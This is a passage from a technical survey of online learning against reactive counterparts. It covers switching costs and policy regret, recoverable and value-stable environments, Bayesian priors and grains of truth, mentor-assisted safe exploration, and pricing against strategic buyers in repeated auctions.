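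An ordinary random walk drifts without limit, so this proof had to let losses leave the usual range from 0 to 1. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, removed this weakness. In their construction, the loss level in each round equals the level in some earlier round plus fresh noise. To find the earlier round, one subtracts from the round's number the largest power of two that divides it, so round 180 builds on round 176 and round 192 on round 128. Over a million rounds, no level is the sum of more than 20 pieces of noise, which keeps the losses within range with high probability. The agent gains information only when it plays different actions in a round and in the earlier round that it builds on, and a single switch can separate at most 20 such pairs. Frequent switching therefore remains necessary. For k actions, the regret is at least

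k^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T).

This settles how fast the unavoidable regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, but only loosely bounds its size. With two actions and a million rounds, the proven lower bound on total regret is about 6, while the mini-batching upper bound for a counterpart with a memory of one round is above 40,000. Much better algorithms may exist for relationships of realistic length, although none can improve the exponent.

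More information helps only against some counterparts. The table gives the rates that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues report or prove, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Counterpart | Agent sees only its own loss | Agent sees the loss of every action |
|---|---|---|
| does not react | √T | √T |
| charges for each change of action | T^(2/3) | √T |
| remembers the last two or more rounds | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
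| has unlimited memory | T | T |

The third row shows that switching fees are not the whole difficulty. If the counterpart can react to the last two rounds in any way it likes, the agent faces the rate T^(2/3) even when it can see what each alternative would have cost. (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this for losses that may drift.)

The lower bounds also assume that conditions keep changing. If each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues keeps regret close to √T despite the penalty for switching. Its number of switches grows only as log log T, which is less than 3 for a million rounds.

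### Counterparts without a fixed memory limit

Many counterparts have no definite m. A customer's trust may depend on years of dealings, with old events counting for less and less. De Farias and Megiddo's flexibility condition covers some of these cases. A counterpart is flexible if an agent can learn roughly what a strategy is worth by following it for long enough, whatever happened before. The bound on the error must shrink as the test gets longer, and it may depend on the length of the test but not on the history. Flexibility is thus stricter than Loftin and Oliehoek's open-endedness, which puts no limit on how long forgiveness may take.

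Fictitious play fails this condition. In the scheduling game, a useful test of the calendar had to be longer than the whole relationship so far, so a test of any fixed length becomes useless once the history is long enough. A shorter test would show 0 even if a shared calendar were worth 3 per round to the agent instead of 2. An agent that spends a shrinking share of its time on tests will never run a useful one.

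An agent can succeed against flexible counterparts by making its tests longer and longer. De Farias and Megiddo proved that their algorithm eventually does as well as the best of a finite set of strategies, but not how soon. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, give a rate of convergence and allow infinitely many strategies, which they call experts. Their algorithm usually follows the expert with the lowest past loss, after adding random noise to the comparison, and occasionally picks an expert at random to explore. When a counterpart may react, the algorithm gives the chosen expert control for a period that grows over time. Longer periods can produce larger losses, so Poland and Hutter had to prove their bounds for losses that increase with time. New experts join the pool gradually, so the agent always chooses among finitely many.

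The experts can even be all the programs a computer could run. The agent then eventually does almost as well, in a certain sense, as any computable strategy. Poland and Hutter call the worst-case speed very slow. Their analysis gives a rate of t^(−1/10), at which halving the average shortfall takes 1,024 times as many rounds. They say a different argument improves this to almost t^(−1/3), which would reduce the factor to slightly more than 8.

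Guarantees of this kind don't count every loss from an early mistake. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* considers an environment in which each expert would have lost nothing if the agent had stayed with that expert's opening action. No agent can follow all the openings, so the paper compares the agent with what an expert could achieve in the agent's situation. By this standard, an agent that has provoked a grim-trigger player does well if it earns 1 per round.

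### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

A cautious developer might want both kinds of regret to be low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that this is sometimes impossible, using a counterpart that looks at the agent's last two actions. A slightly altered version of their example has these payoffs:

- 0.5 if the agent's last two actions were the same and it repeats them
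- 0.9 if its last two actions were the same and it now changes
- 0 if its last two actions differed, whatever it does now

An agent that always plays A earns about 500 over 1,000 rounds. No fixed action earns more, so its policy regret is zero. But playing B in any single round would have earned 0.9, so its external regret is about 400. An agent that alternates between A and B earns almost nothing, so its policy regret is about 500. Its external regret is about zero because its last two actions differ in nearly every round, and in those rounds no other move would have helped.

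The same conflict arises with other patterns. Each time the agent earns 0.9 by changing its action, it earns 0 in the next round, whereas repeating the action would have earned 1 over the two rounds. An agent with sublinear policy regret can therefore change its action only rarely. But then some fixed action would earn at least 0.2 more per round on average than the agent did, if the counterpart's reactions are held fixed.

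The original example pays 1 for a change instead of 0.9, which lets an agent avoid both external and policy regret. By playing A, A, B, B and so on, it would alternately earn 1 and 0, averaging 0.5 like the steady agent. At 0.9, this pattern averages 0.45, so its policy regret grows by 0.05 per round. An agent can then no longer avoid both kinds of regret, although it could keep its external regret at zero by giving up a tenth of its income.

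Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears if both players use stable learning algorithms with low external regret, because both will then have low policy regret too. A stable algorithm's choices hardly change when the other side's last few moves change. EXP3 is stable because each new result shifts its probabilities only a little, whereas tit-for-tat is not because it depends entirely on the last move. Liu and colleagues object that assuming stability restricts how far opponents can adapt. The assumption also allows both players to have low regret of both kinds while defecting against each other, because neither reacts enough to reward a short spell of cooperation.

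### Comparing strategies instead of actions

Policy regret has a further limitation, which is that it compares the agent only with fixed actions. A counterpart might reward taking turns, in which case every fixed action could be poor and an agent could have low policy regret while doing badly. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the agent with other strategies, meaning rules that choose a move on the basis of what has happened so far. They call their measure Repeated Policy Regret, or RP-Regret. Let J be the agent's total expected loss over T rounds:

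RP-Regret = J(agent's strategies, others' strategies) − min over alternatives of J(alternative, others' strategies)

The other players use the same strategies in both terms, but their moves may differ. If the alternative treats them differently, they react to that treatment in all later rounds.

In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round, while a player who defects alone gets 1.0 and the other gets 0. By not defecting, each tit-for-tat player therefore incurs external regret of 0.4 per round, but RP-Regret of at most 0.4 over the whole game. A player who defects before the last round gains 0.4 immediately but loses at least as much later, because the other player retaliates. A player who first defects in the last round keeps the gain because the other has no time to retaliate.

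Under the new measure, 0.6 counts as a good result against tit-for-tat. The measure does not by itself lead players to cooperate, because two players who defect unconditionally also have zero RP-Regret. Each does as well as possible against the other, and both earn 0.2.

With no restriction on alternatives, no agent could keep RP-Regret sublinear. Liu and colleagues identify three necessary conditions, two of them on the alternatives. In their example, an opponent chooses one side of a coin and the agent guesses which. An opponent that knows the agent's probabilities can always choose the side the agent is less likely to guess, so the agent is wrong at least half the time. An alternative free to change every round would guess right every time, and the agent's regret would be at least T/2. The alternative must therefore change slowly. It must also lack perfect recall, because otherwise a single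 fixed rule could tell the round from the length of the history and look up the right guess.

The remaining condition is that the opponent must not have perfect recall. Limiting its memory to the last m rounds is not enough. In the earlier example with the two signalling moves, the opponent looked back only one round, but it copied its own last move each time, so every move carried its grudge into the next round.

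Liu and colleagues rule this out by requiring memory to fade exponentially. Take two histories that agree on the last L rounds and differ before that. For any action, let p and p′ be the probabilities with which the player chooses it after each history. The condition is

1 − γ^(L+1) ≤ p / p′ ≤ 1 / (1 − γ^(L+1)),

where γ is a constant below 1 that measures how slowly memory fades. (It is unrelated to the discount factor.) If γ = 0.5 and the last nine rounds agree, everything earlier can change a probability by only about 0.1%. If γ = 0.9, this takes about 65 rounds.

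The condition also limits reactions to recent events. With L = 0 it applies to any two histories, so an action that is certain after one history cannot be impossible after another. This excludes tit-for-tat, but a version that copies the agent's last move with 90% probability satisfies the condition if γ is at least 0.89.

How much reaction is permissible depends on the algorithm. Liu and colleagues propose three:

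- One uses an idealised optimiser for the full problem. It works under exponentially fading memory, but the optimisation may be computationally intractable.
- Another minimises a simpler local regret, which adds up what the agent could gain by changing its strategy in one round at a time. With two players, the guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8. An opponent that cooperates half the time after one history must then cooperate between about 44% and 56% of the time after every other, however the agent has behaved.
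- A third minimises RP-Regret itself. It requires opponents to have a bounded memory, to change their strategies slowly and to choose every action with some minimum probability whatever has happened.

The third algorithm can handle much stronger reactions, such as those of a tit-for-tat player that makes the wrong move 5% of the time. Such mistakes also prevent players from passing old information forward forever. If a player tries to repeat its own last move but makes a mistake 5% of the time, its move after 44 rounds matches the original with a probability of only about 50.5%.

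When opponents react strongly, the guarantee requires many rounds. Bringing the average RP-Regret down to ε takes a number of rounds on the order of 1/ε⁴ times the total amount by which the opponents' strategies and the alternative change over time. The factor 1/ε⁴ is 10,000 for ε = 0.1 and 100 million for ε = 0.01, before constants and logarithms. The local method's bound also worsens as the history gets longer. When two players have two actions each, it contains a factor that quadruples with each extra round of history.

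Liu and colleagues tested the local method in a stag hunt, a game in which two players earn 1.0 each by hunting a stag together and 0.5 each by hunting hares separately. A player who hunts the stag alone gets 0.1, while the other gets 0.8. In 10,000 runs of 100,000 steps each, all from random starting strategies, the players often settled on hunting the stag. Both players used the same method, so the experiment does not show how it would perform with a partner that reacts differently.

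### Counterparts that follow a fixed rule

The T^(2/3) rate is for conditions that may keep changing in the worst way for the agent. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* shows that √T is possible if the counterpart's rule for reacting never changes. The setting is otherwise harder, because neither side sees the full state of the world. The state resets between episodes, but the counterpart still reacts to the agent's last m policies, including the current one.

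The agent keeps a set of models, each describing both the world and the counterpart, and discards those that fit the data badly. It then proceeds in stages:

1. It finds the combination of a policy and a remaining model that promises the highest reward.
2. It uses this policy for m − 1 episodes and ignores the results, while the counterpart forgets the previous policy.
3. It continues with the same policy and records the results, for up to 2 episodes in the first stage, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on.
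4. It ends the stage early if the results contradict the chosen model.

This last test prevents the agent from spending a very long stage on a policy that looked good only because the agent knew little about it.

The method saves time by rarely changing policy. If no stage ends early, a million recorded episodes take 19 stages, and waiting for a counterpart with m = 10 adds 171 episodes. Mini-batching can change the agent's action more than 21,000 times in a million rounds, and each change may require ten rounds of waiting. The new method's policy regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size of the problem. No algorithm can do better in general, since √T is already the limit with a counterpart that doesn't react.

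A version of the result covers memory that fades gradually instead of ending after m episodes. The counterpart keeps a running impression of the agent and updates it after each policy:

new impression = γ · old impression + (1 − γ) · impression of the current policy

Here the agent has to wait about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes after each change. With T = 1,000,000 episodes, the wait is about 145 episodes for γ = 0.9 and 1,450 for γ = 0.99. Over 19 stages, the waits total about 2,800 and 27,600 episodes, respectively.

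These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The counterpart's reaction must vary smoothly with the agent's policy, so a tiny change in policy cannot cause a large change in the reaction. Observations must reveal enough about the hidden state, and the agent's initial set of models must include the true one. The agent must also find the best policy under partial observation, which is intractable in general even when the model is known.

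## Environments with permanent mistakes: recoverability, prior knowledge and mentors

An agent can recover from a mistake without returning to an earlier situation, as long as it can still earn as much reward as before. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, built a theory on this weaker requirement. Their environments can react in any way to the whole history of the interaction. The agent starts with a list of possible environments that includes the true one. The list may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. The agent tries to bring its average reward per round as close as possible to the best achievable average.

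### Fast and slow forgiveness

An environment is recoverable if the agent can still attain the best long-run average reward after any finite sequence of actions. A trap is a situation from which the agent can no longer do so, so a recoverable environment has no traps.

Ryabko and Hutter also define a stricter condition, value-stability, by comparing two agents. The first takes k arbitrary actions and then learns how the environment works, while the second has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first agent can match the second agent's reward from then on, apart from a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows, such as √k but not k/100.

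Two counterparts in the prisoner's dilemma show the difference. The ten-round counterpart responds to an offence by defecting for ten rounds, whatever the agent does in the meantime, and then cooperates again. The doubling counterpart defects for one round after the first offence, two after the second, four after the third and so on. While either counterpart is defecting, the agent does best by defecting too, which earns it 1 point per round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

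| Offences so far | Total wait, ten-round counterpart | Total wait, doubling counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 rounds | 31 rounds |
| 10 | 100 rounds | 1,023 rounds |
| 20 | 200 rounds | 1,048,575 rounds |

Whatever the agent has done to the ten-round counterpart, it has at most ten rounds left to wait and loses at most 20 points, so this environment is value-stable. The doubling counterpart also forgives every time, so its environment is recoverable. But an agent that offends it at every opportunity commits its tenth offence in round 521 and then waits 512 rounds, and commits its twentieth in round 524,307 and then waits 524,288. Because the wait can be about as long as all the rounds so far, the environment is not value-stable.

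Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any numbered list of value-stable environments, some policy reaches the best long-run average reward in all of them. If the environments are deterministic, the policy works roughly like this. The agent acts as if it were in the first environment on the list that fits its experience. From time to time it picks another environment that would give more reward and acts as if it were in that one. If that reward doesn't arrive, the agent crosses the environment off. These trials never stop, but value-stability keeps the reward lost to them small relative to the time that has passed.

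Recoverability alone gives a weaker guarantee. The agent's average will come arbitrarily close to the best one again and again, but it may fall in between. An example from the paper, retold here with customers, shows why. An agent can make a customer its standard offer, worth 1 each time, or a new offer. An ordinary customer always rejects the new offer, which is then worth 0. Other customers accept it, for 2 each time, once the agent has made it more times in a row than it has made the standard offer in total. They also require a minimum number of standard offers first, which differs between customers, so an early rejection doesn't show that a customer is ordinary.

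As with fictitious play, a proper test takes longer as the history grows. If the customer is ordinary, each test lowers the agent's average to about 1/2. An agent that eventually stops testing will miss the better deal with some other customer. No policy reaches the best average with all of these customers, although each of them is recoverable.

Value-stability is sufficient for learning but not always necessary. An agent that suspects it has met the doubling counterpart can limit how many offences it commits. With ten offences in a million rounds, it would spend about 0.1% of the relationship waiting, while with twenty it would spend all of it waiting.

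### A standard for environments that do not forgive

A grim-trigger counterpart is not recoverable. For such cases Ryabko and Hutter define a worst-case optimal value, the long-run average that the agent can still be sure of attaining after any history. They prove that an agent can learn to reach this value in every environment on its list if temporary losses there are short in the same sense as before.

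Under this standard, as under Loftin and Oliehoek's lenient measure, an agent can provoke a grim-trigger counterpart, earn 1 per round from then on, and still pass. It fails this standard if it keeps cooperating with a counterpart that will never cooperate again, and so earns 0.

A related standard, asymptotic optimality, requires that the agent eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in, so it also doesn't penalize the agent for traps it has already entered. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that meeting this standard is still dangerous. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, and they assume that in the true environment no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. They show that for any event, such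 as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to bring it about.

The proof relies on the agent being unable to rule out that one more attempt at a course of action would bring maximal reward forever. Suppose it has tried the action 50 times and never tries it again. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, the 51st attempt would have brought that reward. An agent with a guarantee for every environment must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies after the 51st attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%.

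The event could also be a customer closing an account for good. Such an agent will eventually cause the event unless it loses every opportunity to do so. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper by one of its authors, concludes: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it."

### Planning from a prior

A Bayesian agent can decline to explore. It assigns a prior probability to each possible counterpart, updates these probabilities after every move, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward. Whether it takes a risk then depends partly, and sometimes entirely, on the prior.

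Suppose that a counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma is either grim or accommodating, meaning that it cooperates whatever the agent does. Let p be the agent's prior probability that it is accommodating, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Cooperating forever is worth 30 with either type. Defecting in round one reveals the type. With an accommodating counterpart the agent can then defect forever, which is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, while with a grim one it gets 14. The expected value of defecting is

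50p + 14(1 − p) = 14 + 36p,

which exceeds 30 if p is greater than 4/9.

| Prior probability of "accommodating" | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 21.2 | cooperate |
| 0.4 | 30 | 28.4 | cooperate |
| 0.5 | 30 | 32.0 | defect |
| 0.8 | 30 | 42.8 | defect |

Suppose two agents put the probability that the same counterpart is accommodating at 0.4 and 0.5. The first will cooperate and the second will defect from the first round. Experience will not bring them into agreement, because both types of counterpart cooperate for as long as the agent does. After a million rounds of cooperation, the cautious agent still puts the probability at 0.4. If the counterpart is accommodating, that agent gives up 2 points per round forever. If the counterpart is grim, the bolder agent ruins the relationship. Greater patience doesn't resolve the disagreement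 either. For a discount factor γ above 1/2, the threshold for defecting is 1 − 1/(2γ), which rises only from 0.44 at γ = 0.9 to 0.50 as γ approaches 1.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a general pattern in environments where one wrong action can mean a permanent loss. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids the actions it considers dangerous, so it never explores enough to correct a biased prior.

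An agent can also stop exploring in an environment where no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a safe action that always pays 1/2 and a risky one that pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the risky action never paying, and spreads the rest over all possible starting steps, favouring earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that 1 is the maximum, trying the risky action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up for good, even if the risky action would start paying at step 101. Cohen and colleagues regard giving up as reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

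Thompson sampling is at the other extreme. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. An agent that puts 0.4 on "accommodating" has a 40% chance of defecting after each draw. It learns nothing while it cooperates, so the odds stay the same. The chance that it gets through ten draws without defecting is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the counterpart is grim, the agent will learn this after it defects and will then defect forever, which is the best it can still do.

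### Counterparts that are learning too

A prior can help only if it gives some probability to the counterpart's actual strategy. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the counterpart is also a Bayesian planner, because its strategy depends on its beliefs about the agent, which depend on the agent's beliefs about it.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves, know their own payoffs and respond optimally to their beliefs. They showed that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a little by changing strategy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates this result.

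An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In an example from Kalai and Lehrer, both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until some set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any prior over these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so the grain-of-truth condition holds. According to Leike and colleagues, the players end up either cooperating forever or both defecting forever after some finite time. A player who initially expects an early defection may defect first, and the other then defects forever in response. From then on, each predicts the other perfectly and receives a payoff of 1 per round.

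The example is also fragile. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider, in which case the grain of truth is lost.

John Nachbar argued that this difficulty is general. His theorem concerns games such as matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others. (It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better in a single round.) As Wyeth and colleagues present it, no set of strategies can have all of these properties at once:

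- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set also contains simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player can find a nearly optimal reply within the set.

In matching pennies, if one player's picks are predictable, the other does best by exploiting them, and the first player must then predict that exploitation.

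Leike and colleagues avoided Nachbar's theorem by using a reflective oracle, which programs can query to learn whether another program will produce a given output with more than a given probability. That other program may also query the oracle. This could lead to a contradiction, because a program could query which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle prevents this by answering such a query at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. The oracle makes it possible to define a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this set because it lacks the property in his list that concerns deterministic strategies.

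Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully and correctly prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They give a reason for caution about applying it to people, which is that all players must use the same oracle. They find this requirement hard to justify, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it cannot calculate how close it has come.

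For players who do not know the game itself, both papers use Thompson sampling instead of Bayes-optimal play. The players' replies then converge to nearly optimal ones for their current situation, which may come after a permanent break. Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling agents among those that explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated.

### Asking for help

A mentor can supply the missing knowledge without the agent risking the relationship. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can hand individual decisions to an advisor. The advisor may perform poorly as long as, in every state, it never takes an action that leads into a trap and has at least some minimum probability ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

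The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's habits. It proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take this action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps.
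3. If the action fails this check, the agent delegates the decision and observes what the advisor does.
4. It updates its beliefs and drops hypotheses that have become very improbable. After a set number of rounds, it draws again.

In the scheduling game with two grim colleagues, this agent would delegate its first move to the advisor, because no tool is safe with both colleagues. If the advisor uses the spreadsheet, the agent can rule out the colleague who prefers the calendar and earn 2 per round on its own from then on. Delegating once removes the average loss of 1/2 per round that no algorithm could avoid without help.

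Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the agent's effective planning horizon in rounds. Kosoy shows that average regret per round shrinks as H^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). With a horizon 16 times as long, average regret halves and delegations double. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound on worst-case regret is vacuous until the horizon exceeds about 28 million rounds, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is as low as 1.

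Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finite lists. Their agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment and a range of policies its mentor might be following. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. To explore, it lets the mentor act, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. The prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring tends to zero. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, who need not be an expert. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

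Mentee is an idealised agent that no computer could run in full, and it isn't guaranteed to catch up by any particular time. Cohen and colleagues also make safety depend on the choice of mentor, whom the user must trust not to cause whatever disaster is at issue. They prefer having the agent defer to a mentor over having the mentor veto risky actions, because people may avoid a dangerous action without being able to recognise it as dangerous. For example, an account manager might never raise a certain subject with a client, yet fail to object when an agent proposes raising it.

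*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a more cautious agent. It also at least matches its mentor and, with a probability that its designers can set as high as they like, avoids causing events of a given complexity that have never happened before. This protection would cover a client's first walkout but not a second.

### A guarantee that counts the traps

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that reward guarantees in Cohen's line of work ignore the agent's earlier errors, since they compare it with the mentor only from the agent's current position. Their own measure starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and evaluates each under the consequences of its own actions. Like policy regret, it penalises the agent for damaging a relationship that the mentor would have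 kept intact. They also criticise Kosoy's assumption of finitely many states, because a real agent hardly ever sees exactly the same situation twice.

One algorithm for handling new situations relies on the assumption that what a mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. The algorithm predicts which action the mentor would take, then looks for a similar state in which it has already asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. It needs no prior knowledge of how the environment works, but the mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known and sufficiently simple class.

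If n numbers describe a state, both total regret and the number of questions over T rounds grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. Dividing by T gives the rate per round, shown here without constants or logarithms:

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Rate per round after one million rounds | Rounds needed to halve the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 16 times as many |
| 3 | 0.18 | 256 times as many |
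| 10 | 0.53 | 4.2 million times as many |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that its bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. Counterparts make n large because the state has to include whatever they remember. If a client's reaction depends on the last ten deliveries, and each delivery is recorded as one number, n is at least 10. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but few clients disclose how much they still trust the agent.

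Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform a mediocre advisor, while Plaut and colleagues promise only that their agent will match its mentor. In exchange, their result allows the mentor to make mistakes, including permanent ones. For example, the mentor may always recommend the spreadsheet. An agent that follows this advice with the colleague who prefers the calendar will earn only 1 per round, even though its regret relative to the mentor will be zero.

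### What the mentor has to know

Kosoy's condition that the advisor never enters a trap is hard to meet when the trap is another person's reaction. Someone who has worked with a colleague for years may meet it with that colleague. Nobody does with a new customer, and even an experienced salesperson can offer only a well-informed prior. A mentor with just a 1% chance of giving permanent offence each time the agent asks has about a 63% chance of doing so within 100 questions.

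These theorems also assume that an action has the same effect whoever takes it, but a counterpart may react differently to an agent than to its mentor. A client might accept a blunt refusal from a manager who has known the firm for a decade and resent the same words from a program. If that manager were the agent's mentor, the agent would wrongly learn that it can safely refuse bluntly too.

Asking takes time as well, which the three guarantees count at most as a number of questions. In the example with the grim and accommodating types, let p = 0.4 and suppose that a mentor knows which type the agent faces. With the answer in hand, the agent can expect 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 points instead of 30. If the answer takes w rounds to arrive and the agent cooperates in the meantime, the expected value is

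30 + 8 · 0.9^w.

An answer is worth 8 points if it arrives immediately and less than 1 if it takes 22 rounds. Waiting does no harm here because the agent can safely cooperate in the meantime. But if the counterpart treats silence as defection, pausing to ask can end the relationship. Asking for help therefore suits slow exchanges such as contract talks better than live negotiation, unless the agent has a holding reply that the counterpart will tolerate.

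Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution without a mentor, such as from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe. Recent work on physical hazards suggests that a good model of the danger can help a lot. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a simulated agent has to steer past an expanding region that pulls it in. At a moderate level of irreversibility, the region captured 63% of unprotected agents and none of those with a filter based on a model of what they could reverse. The filter also raised the success rate from 25% to 50%. At the next level, it cut captures from 85% to 21%. A different filter, which favoured exploration relevant to the task, helped much less, with capture rates of 47% and 71% at the two levels. The experiment used only eight random seeds, and its force field follows fixed laws that a designer can model in advance, while a filter for an agent that deals with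 customers would have to predict which remarks they will not forgive.

A human teammate does not remove the difficulty if the environment adapts to both of them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games in which an assistant helps a person whose preferences it has to infer from the person's actions. If nature, the player that sets the conditions in each round, can react to what the pair has done, there are games in which every learning algorithm has a regret of at least

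T · (M − 1) / (2M + 2),

where M is the number of actions available to the person. With two actions, this comes to at least 167 over 1,000 rounds, and with many actions it approaches 500. The paper's own algorithms therefore come with guarantees only for an environment that ignores what the person and the assistant do.

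## A buyer who refuses good prices to lower later ones

Most of the counterparts described so far react to the agent by a fixed rule. A counterpart with its own goals may instead choose its behaviour to influence what the agent learns. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyses such a counterpart in online advertising. Publishers sell advertising space through automated auctions, one for each page view, and in a sizeable share of these auctions only one advertiser bids. The publisher's income then depends entirely on its minimum price, which the advertiser can accept or refuse. The same advertiser may want thousands of page views a day, so the publisher's software can learn how much the advertiser will pay from its answers. But the advertiser can also work out how its answers affect later prices.

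### When a refusal pays

Suppose that a buyer values each unit of a good at 0.8 and that the seller's algorithm asks for 0.7. If the buyer refuses once, the algorithm lowers the price to 0.3 for good. A buyer with discount factor γ who always accepts 0.7 gains 0.1 per round, which is worth

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ).

A buyer who refuses in the first round gains nothing then and 0.5 in every later round, which is worth

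0 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5γ / (1 − γ).

Refusing is better when 0.5γ > 0.1, or γ > 0.2, so even a very impatient buyer will refuse. At γ = 0.9, refusing is worth 4.5 to the buyer and accepting is worth 1. Over 1,000 rounds, the seller earns about 300 instead of 700.

A more careful learning algorithm does not solve the problem, because the buyer can refuse every price above 0.3 and in effect build a reputation for paying little. Amin and colleagues point out that any algorithm with sublinear external regret will then learn to keep its prices below that limit in nearly all rounds, and that the smaller its regret, the sooner it learns this.

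Policy regret does not measure the loss either. A buyer who refuses everything above 0.3 is not reacting to earlier prices, so policy regret equals external regret here. No fixed price earns more than 0.3 per round from this buyer, so a seller that always charges 0.3 has zero regret of both kinds. But the buyer adopted this strategy only because the seller's algorithm rewards it. If the seller had committed to charging 0.7 in every round, the buyer would have had no reason to refuse.

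Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, who accepts any price up to the good's value:

strategic regret = T · p\* · Pr(v ≥ p\*) − seller's expected revenue

Here v is the buyer's value, which may vary randomly between rounds, and p\* is the best fixed price for a seller that knows how v varies. The seller announces its algorithm in advance, and the buyer picks the strategy with the highest discounted gain. In the example, p\* is 0.8, a truthful buyer would have paid 800 over 1,000 rounds, and the seller's strategic regret is about 500.

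### The limit set by the buyer's patience

The results depend on the buyer's horizon, Tγ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1). In a long relationship this is close to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. For a buyer who, like the seller, does not discount, it equals T.

Amin and colleagues prove that for every seller algorithm there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least Tγ/12. If the buyer does not discount future gains, this bound is T/12, or about 83 over 1,000 rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear strategic regret.

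The proof turns the repeated sale into a single one. The buyer reports a value, and the seller simulates its algorithm against a buyer who has that value and plays optimally. The seller then draws one round of the simulation at random, with probability proportional to its discount weight, and applies that round's outcome. The buyer cannot gain by misreporting, because an honest report already makes the simulated buyer play optimally for the true value. But in a single sale, a seller that does not know the buyer's value must lose a substantial amount for at least some values. A price of 0.5, for example, earns nothing from a buyer with a value of 0.49 and half of what a buyer with a value of 1 would pay. Choosing the price at random reduces the worst-case loss but cannot eliminate it.

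The seller can still learn what a fully patient buyer is willing to pay by posting random prices that don't depend on earlier answers. The buyer then has no reason to lie, so its answers gradually reveal how its value varies. But the seller cannot profit from this knowledge, because the buyer will change its answers once prices depend on them.

### Selling to less patient buyers

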